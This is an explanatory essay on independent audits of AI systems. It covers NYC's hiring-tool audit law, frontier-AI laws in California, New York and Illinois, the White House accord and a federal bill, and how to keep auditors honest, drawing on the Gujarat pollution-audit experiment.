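Even if a proof were easy to produce, it would cover only what its specification states. Suppose the maker proves that, for every possible application, changing the entry in the "gender" box leaves the score the same. Even with a flawless proof, the tool could still give lower scores to everyone called Emily, because the specification doesn't cover names. The maker could add names, but somebody would also have to think of other clues to gender, such as women's colleges, netball and career breaks.

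## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits

Auditors need the company's cooperation for most of these methods, and a company that expects a bad result can decline to be audited. Lawmakers can require audits, and New York City was the first to do so, for hiring tools.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

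The audit compares groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. If a tool passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who pass. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The table shows these calculations for 4,000 invented applications to the CV tool, with only four groups for simplicity.

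| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 1,000 | 480 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 1,000 | 480 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 1,000 | 340 | 34% | 0.68 |

If the auditor had compared only men with women, the rates would have been 49% and 41%, a ratio of 0.84. Comparing only white with Black applicants gives the same ratio. Both are above 0.8, the rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The auditor can see how badly Black women do only by grouping applicants by both race and sex.

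The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.68 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

Some tools only score applicants and leave the recruiter to decide how far down the list to read. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the recruiter interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, then 4% of the men and 1% of the women get an interview. The audit would not show the resulting ratio of 0.25, which is the one that matters to applicants.

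### Why so few audits appeared

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look at 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13.

The study cannot show that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools at all, and others may have used one and decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

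The law clearly covers an employer that rejects low scorers before anyone reads their CVs. An employer that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can argue that it is exempt. Only the employer knows the weights, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons for considering itself exempt. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

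This discretion probably also skewed which audits were published, nearly all of which reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 40 employers commission audits and 20 get ratios below 0.8. If those 20 stop using the tool, or decide the law doesn't apply to them, the public will see only the other 20 audits and might conclude that hiring tools are fair.

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 people who worked in or studied these audits, reached a similar conclusion. It put the blame partly on industry lobbying, which had narrowed the definition of a covered tool, and partly on auditors' difficulty in getting data.

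The city relied mainly on complaints, although it could have investigated employers itself. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

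Two complaints are weak evidence that employers obeyed the law. Applicants who never received a notice would not know they had anything to complain about. Fines for repeat violations can reach $1,500 a day, or more than $500,000 a year, so their size was probably not the main problem. Employers have little reason to fear a fine if nobody checks whether they comply.

### Three state laws on frontier developers

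California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the companies that train the most capable models. The laws set their coverage with numerical thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains one and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The invented training run in the previous section, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would be just over the first threshold. A company can still dispute how the operations were counted, but these thresholds leave less room for argument than a test that depends on whether a recruiter's opinion was also used.

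Under all three laws, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. This includes how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights and uses outside assessors. With each new model, the company must also publish a report with a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report, with basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

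The laws differ more in how they check on companies. The table draws on the statutes and on two law firms' comparisons, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
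| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

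A risk is "catastrophic" only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't cover a model that leads hiring tools to reject thousands of good applicants.

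Because models are available everywhere, the laws may affect customers well beyond the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws have in effect set a national compliance standard. That seems right about the requirement to publish frameworks, since anyone can read them online. It will be true of audits only if companies that do business in Illinois follow the Illinois rule.

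### What an auditor in Illinois will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

The statute limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the developer's framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could approve a company that had failed to report a serious incident, unless the failure also violated the company's framework, which must address incidents too. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly,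 as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

Under Section 10, an auditor can usefully check whether a company follows its own framework, such as a rule that no new model reaches staff before it passes certain tests. But the company writes the framework, so the problem of auditing a company against its own lax policies remains.

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. This right is broad, but the law doesn't specify whether it covers model weights or a version of the model without safeguards. It also doesn't mention interviews with staff, although the auditor must assess whether the senior people in charge have enough power to do their jobs. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect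 secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding later.

The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", a term the act does not define. In the earlier invented example, a company released 200 models or versions and let staff use five of them before testing was complete. One auditor might call 195 out of 200 substantial compliance. Another might say that the five were the most capable models, so the company broke the rule where it mattered most. The report must describe and explain "material deviations", so that list deserves more attention than the overall verdict.

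Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

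Officials can request access to the report, but under the statute they too get it "with redactions". DLA Piper concludes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full text. Lawmakers seem to have expected officials to see it sometimes, because the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests and requires companies to keep full copies for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The attorney general could perhaps obtain a full copy through a lawsuit, but officials would first have to suspect a violation, and the evidence might be in the redacted parts.

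The penalties may also be too small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, their second level of assurance, costs $1 million or more. A company that hired no auditor would face a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation, so the fine alone might not persuade it to pay for a good audit. Embarrassment and fines of up to $3 million for each later violation make skipping the audit less attractive. A company is more likely to buy a cheap, shallow audit, because the act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" but sets no minimum depth, and no detailed standards exist yet for auditing frontier AI.

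### Does New York require an audit?

New York's RAISE Act does not require an independent audit, though several published summaries say it does. Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary, lists a yearly independent audit among the Act's duties, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also refers to audit obligations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill as introduced required an audit but the final version does not.

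New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original frontier AI bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article. The new article requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but does not require it to hire an auditor. The law firm Cooley reads the New York and California laws the same way.

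The amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Some later summaries mix the two versions. For instance, Levi and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that New York counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 people, but the amended threshold is more than 50.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would require a yearly check by an outside verifier. It would improve on the Illinois law in three ways: state officials could inspect the unredacted report, the verifier itself would publish the summary, and the verifier would check whether the company's redactions were justified. From 2029, the state would also have to accredit the verifiers. An Assembly version, introduced later, went to the Committee on Science and Technology. Neither bill had become law by early December.

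According to MultiState, California's own expert group recommended third-party audits, but lawmakers left them out of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting that law into practice, describes an approach in which government trusts companies to design their own risk management but has the power to verify their claims. The law currently relies much more on trust than on verification, and the report says California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

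### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Later reports name SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, were not among the six.

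Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called the accord only "a start". It was one page long, and its four commitments had no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to some, which Stan lists:

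- Each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026.
- It will hire an external auditor by the same date.
- It will announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for them in place by 31 January 2027.
- It will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee, which will review compliance, by 31 January.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline. Semafor, the news site that first reported the deadlines, called the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026).

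The dates are still an improvement on many earlier pledges. From New Year's Day, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have to admit it or not answer. But the companies have promised only to hire an auditor by a set date, with no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could keep that promise by signing a contract on 31 December for a three-week test of one model. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the results. OpenAI might argue that its existing agreements with outside assessors are enough.

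The accord has some connection to binding law. A large frontier developer that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its risk management could break California's ban on false statements. The ban would not cover an accurate statement that an auditor had approved something trivial.

### The federal bill

Congress has considered making audits compulsory. On 4 June 2026, one House member from each party released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected.

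A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. It would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Republican Jay Obernolte is the lead sponsor, and the five original cosponsors included Democrat Lori Trahan. The sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

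OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill on 15 September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Its support is some evidence that a large developer thinks it can tolerate audits, but weaker evidence that the audits would be demanding, since a company that already faces three state laws has good reason to want one federal law and would like its competitors to bear the same costs.

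The next day, Trahan and a colleague urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. Bills expire when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

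Illinois will let developers comply with a future federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Congress could still override the state law with a weaker one.

### Should audits be compulsory?

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Even at $1 million, a yearly audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois law covers. Staff time would add to that, perhaps several times over, but a company of this size can afford it. The objection is much stronger for a small firm such as the maker of the CV tool. New York City made employers responsible for the audit, and those using the same tool could at least share the cost.

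A shortage of auditors is a more serious problem, though its size depends on how many companies a law covers. If a law covered ten developers and each annual audit took 15 people four months, the audits would require the equivalent of 50 people working full-time. Finding 50 people with the right skills and no ties to the developers would be hard but possible by 2028. It would be much harder if lawmakers extended the requirement to everyone who builds products on these models. A mandate would also give people more reason to train as auditors than pledges that companies can drop would.

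Critics can also argue that the methods are too immature to write into law. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench bad policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. Local Law 144 illustrates the danger of acting too early, because the city fixed a formula that misses the top of the ranking, and auditors can satisfy the law by applying it. Illinois avoided this problem by referring to best practice without defining it. Auditors there can adopt better methods as they appear, but a company can also look for an undemanding auditor. Financial auditing is a precedent for passing laws before methods are settled. The United States began requiring audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s, and the accounting profession agreed on its general auditing standards only in the late 1940s.

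Outside audits could expose trade secrets, because a few auditors who had seen inside several developers would know much that each developer would like to learn about the others. On-site work and confidentiality agreements reduce this risk, and companies already accept it when they voluntarily let in outside assessors. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have also promised outside evaluations. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a better reason to control how auditors work than to have no auditors. It is also a poor reason to keep the full report from state officials, who already receive confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal models.

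Companies also worry about liability. Cooley warns that an audit report could show regulators where to look and become evidence in a lawsuit. That is part of the value of audits to the public. But liability already gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and having to pay someone to look for breaches strengthens it. A company's lawyers might prefer "we will test models as appropriate" to "we will test every model for cyberattack skills before staff can use it". The New York bill would partly address this by also requiring verifiers to report where a framework is too unclear for them to judge compliance. The company could ignore the criticism, but it would have more trouble presenting the audit as proof that it was safe.

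## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Illinois will make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, but each developer will choose its own auditor and pay the fee. ISO certificates and most other assessments of AI work the same way. Even a skilled auditor with full access can have a reason to go easy on a company, because it wants to be hired again.

### How a lenient auditor keeps its clients

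The company under audit usually holds four powers. The maker of the CV tool could use them as follows:

- It selects the auditor. The maker can ask three firms how they would treat a pass-rate ratio of 78%, just under the 80% floor, and hire the most relaxed one.
- It pays the auditor, and may offer more work later, such as advice on improving the tool.
- It limits what the auditor sees. The maker might hand over the score logs of two contented customers and keep back the other nine.
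- It can replace the auditor next year.

Auditors can be under pressure to be lenient even if nobody bribes them. Suppose two auditors each have 50 makers as clients, and 15 of each auditor's clients sell unsound tools. The strict auditor fails its 15, and the lenient one passes all 50. If the makers that failed switch auditors, the lenient auditor will have 65 clients next year and the strict one will have 35. The strict auditor can win the 15 back only by lowering its standards.

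Raji and colleagues collected evidence of this from other industries. Car owners were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car, and stations with more services to sell passed more cars that should have failed. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before.

In a similar case in AI, the hiring-software company pymetrics paid academics to audit its product and helped frame the questions they asked. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that researchers protested in an open letter when pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", since several pymetrics employees were co-authors.

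### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many highly polluting plants have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to new audit rules for two years.

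| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anybody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

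The old system already had safeguards. The regulator certified auditors and recertified them every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than most plants paid, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

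Duflo and colleagues also ran repeat checks at some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded that limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors.

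About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For one common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre. The limit was 30, and plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191. The pollution estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues reduced the influence of those plants, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

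Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator behaved, since it seldom took severe action over readings slightly above the limit but threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports probably reduced pollution only where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

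The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warn the effect could fade after two years, for instance if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

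### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same incentives, which may be stronger for frontier AI. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client had hundreds of others to approach, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, and may avoid findings that would put that access at risk.

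The measurements carry over less well to AI audits. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar figures. The CV tool's pass rates are just as easy to check, since a second auditor with the same log should get exactly the same ratio. But two competent, careful auditors testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon could use different prompts, tools and experts and reach different conclusions. A bonus for accuracy would then reward the auditor for agreeing with the checker, and both might settle on the same easy test.

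A checker could still find out whether the auditor ran the tests it reported, read the records it cited, and disclosed what the company had refused to show. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and publishing how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A low rate would be worth knowing about before anyone relied on a single audit.

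Assigning auditors at random would also be harder in AI. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, and sampling waste water is routine. If only three organisations can test a model for a particular danger, choosing among them at random achieves little. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields.

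### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, a case closer to AI, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Part of the audit covers how they handle risks from the algorithms that recommend posts and videos.

Raji and colleagues criticised the proposal for this law because it let platforms choose and pay their auditors. The final text still allows this, with limits. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the year before it, and must promise not to sell any in the year after. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises, publish the report, and send the European Commission an unredacted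 version.

The first reports came out in late 2024, many from large accounting firms. Several included negative conclusions, so auditors will sometimes criticise the platform that chose them. But Gujarat's auditors also reported some violations under the old rules, and they put about 17% of readings above the limit when the true share was over 40%. Nobody systematically repeats the platform audits, so how much they miss is unknown. The Commission's own investigations are a partial check, but the Commission chooses cases on suspicion rather than at random.

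The wording of the law also makes leniency easier than it was in Gujarat. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, so an auditor can please its client by accepting a weak definition of "effective", without having to invent a measurement.

### What algorithm auditors say about their clients

Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people connected with algorithm auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and interviewed ten leading practitioners. When they asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four linked to any results. Several said agreements with clients prevented them from doing so.

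About 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that the client never made, and 65% had no commitment from clients to fix problems within a set time. Half of the third-party auditors and 58% of the second-party auditors lacked data or technical access they needed, but no in-house auditor did. Some interviewees said that companies' lawyers preferred not to know about discrimination, because they thought ignorance gave the company some legal protection.

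The survey was small, mostly American, and predates audits of frontier developers. It included only 11 third-party auditors, and auditors have an obvious reason to blame their clients. The four links are harder to dismiss because they are a count rather than an opinion. More encouragingly for openness, when respondents named the best auditors, they mostly named people who had published their audits.

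### Other ways to choose and pay

A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that companies could no longer shop for a lenient one. But a government in a dispute with a developer could send it a hostile auditor, or send a friendly company a weak one. Choosing auditors at random from the list would limit this, provided the list is long enough and someone independent controls who is on it.

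Companies could also pay into a common fund. A levy of 0.01% on a developer with revenue of $50 billion would raise $5 million a year, enough for several audits at $1 million each, the minimum Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-2. But the fund's managers would have to set the auditors' fee, and a low one would bring back the cheap audits of the old Gujarat system. Even a high flat fee gives an auditor no reason to do more than the minimum unless somebody checks the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend more research rather than any one arrangement, because the Gujarat experiment provides most of the little evidence on the alternatives.

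Insurers could also hire auditors. Brundage and colleagues find this option attractive, though some of them work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from it. Insurers' incentive to reduce risk covers only insured losses, a limit that also applies to that company's AIUC-1 certificate. Some insurers have asked the authorities to let them exclude AI risks from their policies altogether.

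### Who audits the auditors?

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with heavily misstated accounts, the United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It inspects firms that audit listed companies, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that its inspections improved audits by driving weaker firms out of the market. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes Raji's plan for a similar board for AI, which would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits.

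Brundage and colleagues also propose a board. It would be a private non-profit, because an ordinary government agency could not match the industry's salaries, but its standards would need government approval. The industry could still come to influence the board, so they would give many seats to people from outside both AI and auditing. They would also let several governments appoint members, so that no single government could control it.

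Accreditation costs less than regular inspections but, judging by the evidence from Gujarat, is much weaker by itself. It can establish that an auditor is competent, as the new standard for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers is meant to, but it doesn't remove the auditor's reason to please the client. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to state licensing, because studies of accountants, dentists and teachers found that licensing had little consistent effect on quality, and it reduces the number of people who can offer a service. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked accreditation near the bottom of 13 possible rules and compulsory audits at the top.

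Audit firms tend to rate accreditation more highly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, and calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and certified Anthropic's management system, so stricter entry rules would help it against unaccredited competitors. Still, an outsider can easily confirm that the one-page accord lacks both definitions.

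Three other remedies have mixed records:

- Rotation can bring a fresh look. One study found that companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a new lead partner took over the audit. But the three-year limit in Gujarat didn't prevent false reports.
- Publication lets others check an auditor's reasoning, but it can expose secrets and make a company keener to find a lenient auditor. The US accounting board offers a compromise: it keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm corrects the faults within 12 months.
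- Liability makes auditors pay for careless work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, but the risk of ruin had not stopped it from approving the accounts. A small non-profit could not pay for a disaster that it failed to foresee, so strict liability might leave the field to large firms that can afford the insurance.

### Researchers whom nobody pays

Journalists, academics and campaign groups have no clients to lose, but they struggle to get access. Raji and colleagues list several cases in which companies made legal threats against them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and the German group AlgorithmWatch faced threats over its study of Instagram.

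Brundage and colleagues recommend the kind of legal protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and would extend it to auditors who follow established good practice. But a company might struggle to tell a researcher from an attacker until afterwards. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to access some data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

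Outside researchers also choose what they test, usually systems that interest readers or journal editors. They are more likely to test a famous chatbot than a small company's CV tool, so they can supplement paid auditors but hardly replace them.

### California and Virginia begin with the auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes these as bodies that can assess AI models and systems.

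The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the agency must open it by 1 January 2029, and that only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits from that date. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the bills, says the ban applies to any AI audit. Under the narrower definition, a journalist who sends invented CVs to a hiring tool would probably not need to register, because that tests the tool's outputs, not its maker's controls.

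In Xinhua's account, California's new AI laws regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that developers will now need an audit. Illinois' audit mandate will start a year before California's deadline for the register, so firms that no state has vetted may carry out the first compulsory audits of frontier developers.

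The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. Both organizations have an interest, since the alliance represents companies that could face audits, and OpenAI has asked for national rules that would bind its competitors too. The alliance's objection has some merit, because an auditor might have to satisfy different rules in each state.

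Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study licensing verification organisations and recommend a bill, which the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027. A licence would let the state remove a bad auditor. But if developers still choose and pay their auditors, both states will have repeated part of the old Gujarat system, in which firms chose and paid certified auditors.

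### Should verified developers get protection from lawsuits?

Early versions of SB 813, in 2025, would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Xinhua mentions no such protection in the law that Newsom signed.

Supporters argued that protecting certified developers from liability would give developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny voluntarily. Courts are slow, judges and juries seldom know much about AI, and a careful developer can't predict what they will count as reasonable care. A verifier could set out in advance what reasonable care requires and update those requirements every few months. The law could also limit the protection by only presuming that a certified developer had been careful, so an injured person could still win by proving otherwise.

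Critics replied that injured people would suffer for the verifier's mistakes. The company usually holds the evidence of carelessness, so even a limited presumption could be very hard to overcome. CDT has warned more generally that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

The protection would also make the conflict of interest worse. If a developer expects $10 million a year in claims and a certificate would defeat 60% of them, the certificate is worth $6 million a year, far more than a $1 million audit costs. The developer then has a strong reason to seek a certificate, and an equally strong reason to seek it from the verifier most likely to grant it. State approval of verifiers would help only if the state noticed which ones were lenient. The regulator in Gujarat had the power to remove bad auditors but did not stop the false reports.

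Supporters are right that a voluntary scheme needs some reward, but lawmakers could choose a safer one than protection from lawsuits, such as preference in government contracts. If they do offer that protection, it should lapse when a developer has hidden evidence from the verifier, and someone other than the developer should choose the verifier.
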